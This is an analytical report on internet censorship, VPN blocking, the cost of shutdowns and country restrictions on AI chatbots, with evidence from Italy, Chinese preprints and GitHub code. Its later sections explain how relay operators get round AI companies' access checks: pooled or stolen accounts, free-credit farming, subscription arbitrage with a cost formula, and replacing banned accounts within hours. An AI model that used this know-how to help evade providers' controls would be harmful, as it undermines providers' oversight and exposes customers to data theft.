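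Russian websites have meanwhile made VPNs more tiresome to use. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a VPN to reach friends on WhatsApp, then turns it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's site blocks VPN users. She carries a second phone to check for messages from clients. Websites can do this without any detection at the network by blocking known VPN addresses.

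### Mobile shutdowns and "white lists"

Since about 2024, Russia has also moved towards allowlists, which officials call "white lists". Dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026) describes a growing number of restrictions that leave only approved services reachable. So far, these mainly affect phones. According to Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026), the VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. They lasted from a few hours to three days, and wired connections often kept working. Amnezia sells a way around such restrictions, so an independent count would be more reliable.

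A white list that admits an approved shop's address may also admit other sites on the same server. According to The Moscow Times, in August 2026 the digital ministry told hosting companies, content networks and web protection services to move approved sites into separate address ranges, so that VPNs and banned sites would not benefit. If the companies comply, circumvention will lose much of the protection it gets from shared addresses, though the companies will bear some expense.

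Approved sites can also misuse their position. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that the ministry found banned content, including VPN advertisements, on white-list sites. Someone therefore has to keep checking approved sites after they join the list.

Some of the damage falls on industries the government wants to help. Many foreign code libraries have refused connections from Russian addresses since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so software companies used VPNs to reach them. When Roskomnadzor blocked the VPNs, developers complained that they could no longer work. The regulator responded by planning a state-run VPN for them, according to IntelliNews' *Russia plans a state-run VPN* (2026). Every such exemption gives the censor another group of users to monitor. Nevertheless, *The Great Russian Firewall*, a study from the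 Warsaw research centre OSW, describes a fully effective information blackout in Russia as unlikely.

### Estimating the cost of a shutdown

The simplest method multiplies a country's daily gross domestic product (GDP) by the share that comes from the digital economy. For Iran, ASL19 gives a calculation by the fact-checking project Factnameh:

4% × $1,016 million = about $41 million a day

Over the 88 days of the second shutdown, this comes to about $3.6 billion, or nearly 1% of Iran's annual GDP. Other estimates of the daily cost vary widely. A deputy minister put direct losses in the digital sector at about $14 million, according to Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*. The communications minister put the figure at more than $35 million, according to Iran International. A representative of the Chamber of Commerce estimated up to $80 million, including indirect losses.

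Factnameh's formula wrongly assumes that the digital economy produces nothing during a shutdown and that the rest of the economy loses nothing. Some Iranian online businesses kept working on the domestic network, and some customers probably only delayed their purchases. But the formula also leaves out losses in ordinary trade and from businesses that never reopen. DW gives the example of women in small towns who sold dried fruit and handmade clothes online. The formula could therefore overestimate or underestimate the total loss.

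Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts the worldwide cost that year at $19.7 billion, including $11.9 billion for Russia. It uses a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks, whose results Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* calls "rough estimates". The Russian total includes $3.73 billion for a restriction that let only about the first 16 kilobytes load from many Western websites. Top10VPN chose to count this as an outage. The site reviews VPNs and openly campaigns against shutdowns.

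The Internet Society (2025) uses a more careful method to try to separate the effect of a shutdown from the effect of the unrest that led to it. It first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how GDP changes with the predicted shutdowns. This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely through new shutdowns. That is doubtful for elections, since investors may delay investing until they know who has won.

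A shutdown's estimated cost can depend more on the method than on any of the data. In the Internet Society's worked example, a ten-day shutdown in India in 2021 costs about $83 million. The Iranian formula, applied to the same GDP with the same 4% digital share, would give about $11 billion, more than 100 times as much. The example uses an illustrative coefficient, so it isn't a finding about India, but the gap shows that a headline figure means little without its method. Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), who also worked on the Internet Society's calculator, warn that broad GDP estimates may mislead.

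Iran didn't reopen the gateway quickly despite the high costs, but those costs probably led the government to exempt some of the people who bore them. According to ASL19, the exemption scheme, Internet Pro, followed meetings between digital business groups and senior officials after the January shutdown.

### VPN restrictions in democracies

Lawmakers in democracies have begun to look at VPNs because of age-check laws, such as US state rules for pornography sites and Australia's restriction on social media for under-16s. A VPN can defeat such rules when they depend on location. Utah, for example, tried to make pornography sites potentially liable when a minor uses a VPN to avoid an age check. A cautious site would then have to check every visitor's age or block known VPN addresses.

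Jones (2026), in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try*, argues that effective bans would require identity checks, network surveillance and control of devices on a scale that most liberal democracies won't accept. In Jones's account, each restriction moves the problem to another layer. If a government blocks commercial VPNs, people can rent private servers. If it removes an app from the official store, people can install it from elsewhere, and stopping that requires control over what a phone will run. California is already moving in this direction for a milder purpose. From 2027, it will make providers of commercial operating systems responsible for knowing a user's age.

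Evidence from Iran and Russia largely supports this argument. Iran stopped nearly all tunnels only by closing the gateway to almost everyone, and it then needed identity checks to let some people back in. Blocking tunnels can also have an economic cost, because companies use the same technology for remote work. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* says that blocking VPNs and secure connections can disrupt company payments, login checks and email.

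Supporters of partial restrictions can reply that a law can be useful without stopping everyone. Most people in China who knew about circumvention had never tried it, and a 13-year-old may be easier to discourage than an adult with a bank card. On this view, Iran is the wrong comparison, because nobody in Utah or London needs to stop every tunnel. Jones accepts that governments can make particular sites and apps harder to reach, so the two sides disagree less about the technology than about the value of a partial effect.

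The reply is strong when harm rises with the number of users and the easiest alternative is harmless, but weaker when the alternative is worse than what was blocked. Age-check laws in the US increased searches for a large pornography site that ignored them, and one VPN company's founder told Jones that bans would push casual users towards free VPNs that sell their data. For AI, friction could plausibly reduce the number of children who use a particular chatbot, but it would do little to stop a few determined people who want to use a model for something dangerous.

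### Exam rooms, classified networks and laboratories

Several governments have shut down the internet nationwide to prevent cheating in exam rooms. Ohlsen reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Sudan did so ten times, for about three and a half hours each, and Iraq three times, for about 90 minutes. Top10VPN estimates that exam shutdowns cost more than $140 million worldwide in 2025. Jordan limited the damage that year by restricting only messaging apps, for up to 90 minutes at a time, on a few phone masts near exam centres.

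A school can do better by collecting phones at the door and providing the computers itself. Each computer then needs to reach only the exam server, or nothing at all. This works in a school or any other organisation when people need few destinations, the organisation manages every device, and nobody brings a personal phone.

| Setting | Destinations needed | Devices and phones | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
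| Exam room | One or none | School computers; no phones | Supervision and searches for a few hours |
| Classified network | Internal systems | Managed computers; no phones in secure rooms | A second computer for internet work; slow transfers |
| Isolated laboratory | A few internal servers | Managed computers and instruments; phones left outside | Staff carry data and updates across by hand |
| Ordinary office | Hundreds or more, often changing | Managed laptops, but phones everywhere | Constant requests for new sites |

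The phone condition is the easiest to overlook. If an employee can photograph a screen and send the picture to a chatbot over mobile data, the office allowlist only slows them down. Classified sites therefore control the room as well as the network. They also need rules for drives and other portable media, which can carry documents out or a downloaded model in.

Lost work rises quickly once people need sites outside the approved list. Suppose each person in a 500-person office needs an unlisted site twice a week and loses 15 minutes each time. The firm would lose 250 hours a week, equivalent to more than six full-time jobs, and reviewers would have up to 1,000 requests to check. If they approve nearly everything to keep up, the list grows, and so does the chance that an approved site offers a way around the controls.

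An organisation can reduce this burden by isolating only the machines that hold its most sensitive material, such as unreleased designs or patient records. Staff who need both an isolated machine and a connected one then have to switch between them. The inconvenience gives them a reason to copy files from the isolated machine to the connected one, so the organisation also has to control that copying.

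## Where has AI been blocked by country, and did use fall?

An AI service may be unavailable in a country because the government blocks it or because the company refuses to serve people there. China is the clearest example of a government that blocks foreign chatbots for the whole population. Refusals by American companies affect more countries, including Russia, Iran and Cuba. The effect of either on use is hard to measure because most of these countries never had the services, so there is no earlier usage to compare with. Researchers have instead looked for traces of AI in scientific papers and code.

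### Who blocks and who refuses

Voidly, which tracks internet censorship and also sells a VPN, separates the two causes in *AI is blocked two ways* (2026). It lists Iran, Russia, Cuba, Belarus, Syria and Venezuela as countries where US companies decline to offer their chatbots because of American sanctions and export controls.

| Country | What the government does | What the main US chatbot companies do |
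|---|---|---|
| China | Blocks ChatGPT and Gemini; Claude's site was reachable in April 2026 | Refuse users |
| Russia | No clear national block on these chatbots in April 2026 | Refuse users |
| Iran | Cut off nearly all foreign traffic for much of early 2026, but approved ChatGPT during a partial reopening | Refuse users |
| Belarus, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | No reliable measurements | Refuse users |
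| Italy | Banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 | Serve users |
| Sweden | Blocks ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek on some government staff's work computers | Serve users |

Companies change which countries they serve over time. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) used archived web pages to trace where OpenAI offered ChatGPT. OpenAI opened it to most of Ukraine in February 2023, Saudi Arabia that August, and Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon in November. It still excluded China, Iran and Russia in 2024.

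In China, both the government and OpenAI restrict access to ChatGPT. Someone who gets past the Great Firewall still has to get past OpenAI's own checks, which originally required a phone number as well as an IP address from a permitted country. In Russia, OpenAI's restrictions would keep most people out even if the government did nothing.

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. Masnick (2026) describes the order as an export control prompted by a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Geo-restriction could not have enforced the order, because an IP address gives a rough location but not a nationality. A French engineer working in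 Texas has the same kind of IP address as an American colleague. This may be why Anthropic disabled the models for everyone.

Maps of where AI is "banned" often don't distinguish government blocks from companies' decisions not to offer their services. Surfshark, another VPN company, based its map on web searches, companies' lists of supported countries and, where no list existed, Apple's app store. A country can be missing from such a list because of a ban or sanctions, or because the company hasn't launched there yet.

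### Is Claude really reachable in China?

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit, collects results from volunteers in many countries who test whether websites load. OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* calls this the largest open dataset on internet censorship. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) draws on OONI's results from 12 to 25 April 2026 for five web addresses used by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI. In China, every test of ChatGPT and Gemini failed, and every test of Claude succeeded.

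Voidly gives only 14 "probes" for each of these results, but each probe is probably a summary of one day's tests. The period was 14 days long, and Voidly's later records are daily summaries. One for Georgia on 18 July 2026, for example, covers two tests of ChatGPT's site. Fourteen single tests also couldn't produce the 6.2% failure rate that Voidly reports for ChatGPT in Russia, since one failure in 14 would already be 7.1%.

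The Chinese result therefore probably covers all 14 days, though the number of tests behind it is unknown. Even one test a day would be good evidence against a consistent block on Claude. If the firewall had stopped one attempt in five, the chance of 14 independent tests all succeeding would be about 4% (0.8¹⁴). But the volunteers may have used only a few networks, so Claude could still have been blocked in some parts of the country.

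A site can also be reachable but unusable. Voidly warns that a provider's refusal looks like normal access in this data, because the page loads even if the user can't sign up. Claude's site, for example, was reachable through the Great Firewall, but Anthropic refused Chinese users. The authorities may have seen little need to block a service that already refused these users, but China blocks ChatGPT even though OpenAI also refuses them. The block on Gemini, which uses a Google address, may be part of China's older block on Google's services.

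The measurements are much less informative outside China. Voidly labels any failure rate above 0% and below 50% as "interference". All five addresses in Russia get this label, with failure rates between 3.8% and 8.1%, but so do results from the United States, Britain and Germany. Websites fail to load for many ordinary reasons, so the Russian figures don't establish a state block.

Single records can be even more misleading. Voidly classed the Georgian result as a block because one of the two tests failed. In a Voidly record from Iran on 20 May 2026, all four name lookups for Claude's site failed. Iran had closed its international gateway to nearly everyone at the time, so the record is not evidence of a block aimed at Claude. Voidly no longer accepts this type of record as evidence of a block, and is reviewing the counts in *AI is blocked two ways*. Those counts were the basis for its claim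 that many governments block Hugging Face, a site for downloading open-weight models.

### DeepSeek, Grok and bans on government computers

Australia, Germany and the United States are among the countries that have sought to limit use of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, over alleged security risks, according to a news agency story on LexisNexis. A government can limit an app's use by banning it from official devices, asking app stores to remove it or ordering internet providers to block it. Only the last is a national network block, and a ban on official devices leaves the public free to use the app.

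Sweden's restrictions apply to government staff, although a headline such as Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) could suggest a national ban. Staff of the Government Offices have been unable to use ChatGPT or Claude from their work computers since 26 October 2026, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). The offices had already blocked DeepSeek. They still allow Microsoft's Copilot, and some employees can use ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform. The official in charge of digital systems said that AI services without a formal agreement with the offices could harm information security. The Swedish tax agency has a similar block.

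These are controls that governments place on their own staff, as employers. They show that many states want to keep official documents out of systems they have no contract with, but not whether a state could keep its citizens from using a chatbot.

OONI has too little data to confirm most restrictions on newer chatbots. Voidly found fewer than ten records each for DeepSeek and xAI's Grok across all countries in its April period. That period was also too late to capture the temporary national blocks on Grok reported in early 2026. A short block can easily go unrecorded if nobody runs a test while it lasts.

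### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is the best place to compare use before and after a ban, because people there had been free to use ChatGPT for four months when the data protection authority announced one on 31 March 2023. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

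Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared more than 8,000 users of the programming site GitHub in Italy, France and Austria. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. They thought the developers had lost time finding ways around the ban.

That 50% figure covered only releases, which are finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to install. On an average day, 2.4% of the users studied published one, and the ban appeared to cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The effect appeared only among users who had listed an employer or another organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, even in that group.

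*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) later replaced the earlier paper. It studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant change in output for Italian users as a whole. Experienced users, whose accounts dated from before 2017, also showed no systematic change in overall output, though they closed slightly fewer of the problems reported in their projects.

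Less experienced users became more active. Their chance of recording any output on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. After the authors corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the evidence for the rise in accepted changes remained clear, but the evidence for the rise in output was weaker. The authors suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been wasting beginners' time, or that the chatbot may have distracted them.

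Their evidence of circumvention is indirect. On 3 April, the first working day after the ban, Italian interest in VPNs rose by about 52 points on Google's search scale, then faded over the next three days. The scale measures relative interest, not numbers of people. The number of people using Tor through unlisted servers, which are harder to block, was about 9% higher over the week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. The researchers had no daily data on VPN use and call the evidence tentative.

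The search figures show that many people in Italy looked for a way round the ban almost immediately, as people in China did when the government suddenly blocked Instagram. We can't tell from them how many succeeded, since interest in VPNs could have faded because people had found one that worked or because they had given up.

Steady output doesn't prove that developers got round the ban either. GitHub Copilot, which also used OpenAI's technology, still worked. Many companies forbid VPNs on work computers, so developers may have relied on Copilot or managed without AI for a week. Nobody measured ChatGPT use itself, so we don't know how far it fell in Italy.

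### Did scientists in restricted countries use ChatGPT anyway?

Bao and colleagues tried to measure use more directly by looking for ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before journal publication. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". If OpenAI's restrictions had worked, these words should have spread much less in papers from China, Iran and Russia.

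The researchers had ChatGPT polish 25,000 abstracts, then trained a classifier to distinguish the polished versions from the originals. It used all the words in each abstract, giving more weight to distinctive ones. Four standard statistical methods each estimated the probability that ChatGPT had helped, and the classifier labelled an abstract as assisted if the average was above 50%. On abstracts not used in training, it was right 97% of the time for biomedical papers and 94% for papers from arXiv, a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science.

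The researchers then applied the method to about 234,000 preprints from two biomedical servers and 106,000 from arXiv, posted between 2019 and March 2024. They estimated that by August 2023 scientists were using ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints. The share was 22.3% for preprints from China, about twice the 11.1% for those from countries with legal access.

The abstract of their paper describes use as "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which is best read as percentage points, because a relative difference of 7.7% would mean 11.9% against 11.1%, and that doesn't fit a Chinese figure of 22.3%. In the main analysis, which adjusted for subject and month, the gap was 7.9 points on the biomedical servers and 2.2 points on arXiv. *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (Price, 2025) gives the abstract of the version published in *Quantitative Science Studies*, which has the same 12.6% and 7.7%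 figures.

Some of this use could have involved other models, but probably not much. ChatGPT accounted for about 90% of Google searches for AI chatbots, and its main American rivals had similar country restrictions. China's first major chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public on 31 August 2023, after the gap had appeared.

The researchers looked separately at the ten weeks before Google announced its own chatbot, when ChatGPT was the only major one available, and found no significant gap in their main analysis. This is weak evidence on whether the restrictions worked, because hardly anyone seems to have been using ChatGPT for abstracts yet. The estimated starting level for biomedical papers was 2.6%, close to the classifier's false-positive rate of about 2% on papers written before ChatGPT existed.

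In two alternative analyses, which assigned papers to countries by the location of only the first author or only the last author, AI use on arXiv in those ten weeks was significantly lower in restricted countries, by 2.5 and 2.9 points respectively. Much of this gap may be classifier error, because the classifier's false-positive rate on arXiv was already 1.7 points lower for restricted countries before ChatGPT was released. The argument that restrictions failed therefore depends on the later months, when many more people were using AI.

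### What if demand was simply higher in China?

The restrictions may have reduced ChatGPT use even though use was higher in restricted countries. Over 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, where scientists have a strong reason to want help with English. If 35% of Chinese preprints would have involved ChatGPT without restrictions, the actual figure of 22.3% would mean the restrictions cut use by over a third. Chinese scientists would still have used it twice as much as scientists elsewhere.

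Bao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries over the whole period, which makes the result harder to explain by language alone. But South Korean and Chinese scientists may differ in many other ways, such as the pressure to publish and the money available for human editors. On the biomedical servers, use was also higher in the other restricted countries, mainly Russia and Iran, than in countries with legal access, though lower than in China.

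Scientists are also better placed than most people to get round a block. Like the people in China who most often get round blocks, they tend to be well educated and have foreign contacts, and many already need blocked sites for their work. A research group can use ChatGPT to polish an abstract if just one member has access, so the share of papers that involve ChatGPT can be much higher than the share of scientists who can reach it. Bao and colleagues accept that scientists may be unusually skilled or motivated, and that the result may not apply to other work.

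The study shows that restrictions failed to keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science. The researchers suggest this was because a market in workarounds grew up soon after ChatGPT was released, though they did not measure that market directly. Their claim that the restrictions were ineffective goes beyond this evidence, because it requires knowing how much scientists would have used ChatGPT without the restrictions.

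Later work has not settled whether country restrictions reduced AI use in scientific writing. Liang et al. (2025) used a different method, based on word frequencies, and estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers. This supports the finding that such use spread quickly, but the study did not test the effect of country restrictions.

### Programmers show the opposite pattern

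The results for program code are very different from those for scientific abstracts. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, which are small, self-contained units of a program. They applied it to public GitHub code from six countries and estimated that, by December 2024, AI was writing the following shares of new functions.

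| Country | AI-written share of Python functions | OpenAI and its main US rivals serve the country? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | Yes |
| Germany | 24.3% | Yes |
| France | 23.2% | Yes |
| India | 21.6% | Yes |
| Russia | 15.4% | No |
| China | 11.7% | No |

The two restricted countries are at the bottom, and China's share is less than 40% of the US share, as one would expect if refusals and blocks reduced use. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that sanctions may do little to stop individuals but have more effect inside companies. A company has to consider contracts and legal risk, and its programmers may need a model connected to their tools all day, which is harder through an unreliable tunnel.

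But the comparison has much the same weakness as the one between scientists, because nobody knows how much AI Chinese and Russian programmers would have used without restrictions. Germany and India also trail the United States, though both have full access to the same services. Chinese programmers also had legal domestic models by then, so the loss of American models can't by itself explain a low overall share of AI-written code. The Chinese figure may also be unrepresentative, since many developers there use Gitee, a domestic site, instead of GitHub.

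The two studies are compatible. Someone polishing an abstract needs a chatbot for a few minutes and may gain a lot from it, especially if English is not their first language, while a programmer relies on it every day. A restriction that makes access slow or unreliable could therefore discourage use in programming but have little effect on scientific writing. No study has tested this explanation by following the same people before and after a lasting block.

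### Do people switch to another chatbot?

Where American chatbots are unavailable, many people use DeepSeek. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, with low use in North America and Europe. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a bank card, which matters in countries cut off from Western payment systems. According to the news agency story, it was also often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, so some people may have used it without looking for an alternative to ChatGPT.

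These percentages are shares of the AI market, so they don't show how many people would have chosen ChatGPT if they could. Belarus and Cuba have low AI use overall. The Chinese figure is also surprisingly high, since it leaves only 11% for all of DeepSeek's competitors in a country with several large chatbots.

The measurements come from Microsoft's own software and probably give a poor picture of some restricted countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) says that the company starts with the share of its users who engage with AI, then adjusts for how many people have desktop computers and how much they use phones instead. Phone use is therefore partly an estimate. If the system uses IP addresses to place people in countries, it would also assign anyone using a foreign tunnel to the wrong country.

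Overall AI use has grown quickly in several restricted countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of people using AI rose by 31.4% in Iran, 27.6% in Belarus and 24.6% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. All three were among the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest. These are relative increases, so a 30% rise from a share of 10% would bring it to 13%.

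The Iranian result needs particular caution because the government closed the country's international gateway to nearly everyone for about 50 of the quarter's 90 days. Microsoft counts anyone who used an AI product during the period, so people who used one only while the gateway was partly open would still be counted. The number of users could therefore have risen even if the average Iranian spent far less time using AI products.

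If people in these countries are mostly moving to DeepSeek, the restrictions have different results for different governments. China wants its citizens to use domestic models, so DeepSeek's dominance there is a success for its government. American refusals to provide service may have kept most people in Belarus or Cuba from using ChatGPT and Claude, but they have also left a Chinese competitor with few American rivals there.

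## Can blocked models still be reached through resellers?

When an AI company refuses to serve a country, a tunnel isn't enough to get access, because the company also checks the account. It may ask for a foreign phone number, a bank card with a matching billing address, or proof of identity, none of which a tunnel supplies. By contrast, a newspaper blocked by a government usually still wants its readers, so anyone who reaches its website through a tunnel gets the same pages as a reader abroad.

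The commercial proxies that many people in China use for general browsing can therefore load the sign-in page of ChatGPT or Claude, but the customer still needs an account that OpenAI or Anthropic accepts. Many people use someone else's. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED report from mid-2026, describes a trade in ready-made accounts on shopping sites and messaging apps, and a newer business, the relay, which keeps the accounts and sells access through them.

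### How a relay works

A relay is a server outside the restricted country whose operator holds a pool of accounts with one or more AI companies. Customers pay the operator for a key that works only on the relay. The relay checks the key on each request, forwards the request to the AI company under one of the pooled accounts, and returns the answer. In China, where people call relays transfer stations, customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*). They need neither a foreign bank card nor a VPN.

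The AI company can read the prompt but can't tell who wrote it. It sees only an address in a permitted country and an account that passed its checks, and several people's requests arrive under that one account. As with a tunnel, a Chinese block on OpenAI's own addresses has no effect, because the customer connects only to the relay. Only the relay operator knows both who is asking and which model the request goes to.

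The technology is ordinary. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) notes that companies typically run the same kind of server to store repeated answers and reduce their AI bills. Legal services also offer many AI companies' models through one interface, under agreements with those companies. Relays of the kind Qian describes have no such agreements and exist to get round the AI companies' rules.

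Qian describes a market in which some people supply accounts, others run the relays, and others buy access in bulk and resell it to individuals. Hardly anyone does all three. If an AI company bans a relay's accounts, the operator can buy more from the same suppliers, and customers can move to another relay in the meantime. According to Qian, a replacement can be running within hours.

### Why the discount is possible

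Relays often charge much less than the AI company does, even though a blocked service usually costs more than an unblocked one. Qian found that relays typically charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%.

Some of the supply costs operators little. AI companies give free credit to new accounts, and suppliers open many accounts to collect it. They also resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised an investigation by Matt Lenhard, also lists stolen credit cards, reversed card payments and other companies' poorly protected customer-support chatbots as sources. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from theft. Culpium's *AI Flash Boys, Pulling Wool, and China's Fight to Catch the US* also describes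 bulk discounts. Microsoft, for instance, takes up to 75% off OpenAI's models for customers who can wait up to a day for an answer. The wait makes this discount useless for interactive programming, but it would suit someone who wanted a large number of answers.

Flat-rate subscriptions leave room for a discount even without fraud. In a reply to *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, one commenter estimates that a $200 monthly Claude subscription gives access to around $4,000 worth of tokens at pay-per-use prices. Most subscribers presumably use only part of their allowance, but a relay can sell the rest of it to other people. Its cost for each dollar's worth of tokens is then

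cost = S / (V × u)

where S is the price of the subscription, V is the pay-per-use value of the full allowance, and u is the share of the allowance that the relay sells before the AI company bans the account. The table uses the commenter's figures and a selling price of 14 cents.

| Share of allowance sold before a ban | Relay's cost per $1 of tokens | Profit or loss at 14 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 cents | 9 cents |
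| 50% | 10 cents | 4 cents |
| 25% | 20 cents | −6 cents |
| 5% | $1.00 | −86 cents |

Bans therefore affect the market mainly by raising the relay's costs. At these figures, the relay loses money if the company bans the average account before the relay has sold about 36% of its allowance. The company would have to ban the average account after 5%, or about a day and a half of steady use in a 30-day month, to make the relay pay as much for usage as an official customer. Some customers might still pay the relay that much, since they can't legally buy at the official price.

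The calculation leaves out staff, servers and the price of obtaining accounts, and it doesn't apply to accounts that cost the operator nothing. But it suggests that pricing is part of the problem. An AI company could shrink the discount by making its subscriptions less generous, but its heaviest legitimate users would also get less for their money.

### What customers risk

The relay operator can read every prompt and every answer. Programming tools send the model long extracts from a project's code, so the operator may end up with much of a company's software. Qian reports that, according to several Chinese developers, operators use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the customers' logs, which AI developers could use as training data and criminals could use for fraud or blackmail. Qian could not verify that operators systematically sell logs, but collections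 of Claude's answers with no stated origin circulate openly, and relays are one possible source.

Customers also can't be sure which model answered. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on services that sell unofficial access to AI models. Among papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024, the researchers found 92 projects whose public code called a language model over the internet, and 21 of these used an unofficial service. They then searched other public code for the same services and arrived at 17 services and 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where AI companies restrict access, such as China.

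The researchers then tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025. They sent the same questions to eight models on each service and to the official versions. To identify the model behind each of the 24 offers, they compared its answers to specially chosen questions with a database of known models. This fingerprinting method was right 96% of the time on servers whose model they already knew.

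Eleven of the 24 offers (46%) failed the test. Two services sold GPT-5 but returned answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. In four of the 11 failures, though, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, possibly because the method doesn't reliably distinguish closely related models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in quality even though its fingerprint matched, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed it. The model answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google but about 37% through each of the three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

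Higher prices did not predict better answers, but the audit's 24 offers from three services are too few to rule out a link. The audit covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but not Claude, the main attraction for many relay customers. It is good evidence that some sellers substitute or weaken models, but it does not show how common this is across the market. Qian's article overstates the audit's reach by describing it as covering all 17 services.

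Customers have little recourse if they receive the wrong model. The researchers found that individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

### How many relays are there?

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru scanned the internet for relays and confirmed 10,867 in eight days. The total later passed 80,000. Further scanning would find more relays even if their number stayed the same, so the increase doesn't show that the market grew. Some relays may also have closed or moved to a new address since Team Cymru first found them.

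Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related open-source programs. This probably made them easier to find, and relays that use other software may be missing from the count. The 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. An AI company that refused every connection from the largest host would therefore stop at most that share, and would also block every legitimate customer there.

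Team Cymru gave the addresses to the affected AI companies, which can use them to look for accounts to ban. But the address where customers reach a relay may differ from the one the AI company sees. Seven sponsors of one of the two programs sell connections through home internet addresses, which look much like those of ordinary customers.

The headline about 80,000 servers helping users in China somewhat overstates the evidence. According to Cimpanu, the researchers analysed a sample of 100 servers and found that most of the traffic came from China. Some groups of servers seemed to be getting round country restrictions, and others seemed to be collecting answers on a large scale. Cimpanu says criminals also use relays to hide activity from stolen AI accounts and to run illegal services such as "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images. Nobody has published a breakdown of all 80,000 servers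 by purpose.

More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays in the United States, or about 13 per relay. If all 80,000 relays had the same average, they would serve around a million addresses. This estimate is rough because the group was not a random sample, an office full of programmers may share one address, and one customer may use several relays.

### What traffic volumes can't prove

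Over eight days in late August 2026, the Chinese and Hong Kong addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes to those 304 relays and downloaded more than 7. Team Cymru also found 17 relays that sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. These 17 uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

Team Cymru considers the large uploads consistent with automated querying, which could be a sign of distillation. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Markovic notes that the researchers could not read the prompts or answers, so they could not confirm the purpose.

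Ordinary programming could produce the same ratio. For each step, a coding assistant typically sends the model the conversation so far and the relevant files, and the model may return only a few changed lines. Collecting answers for training might even produce a lower ratio, because short questions can draw out long answers. The volumes show that people use these relays heavily, but not whether the users are a laboratory copying a model or a few hundred programmers at work.

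### From blocked addresses to identity checks

In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API requests from countries it didn't support, including China. The block mainly checked where a request came from, so a relay in a permitted country could get around it.

In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any organisation more than 50% owned by companies from an unsupported country, wherever it operates. It did so partly because Chinese companies could lawfully use Claude through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says such companies could face legal demands to share data with their governments, and could use Claude to improve competing models. The rule applies even to a subsidiary whose connection, bank card and office are all in Singapore, so no network check could enforce it. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the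 "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

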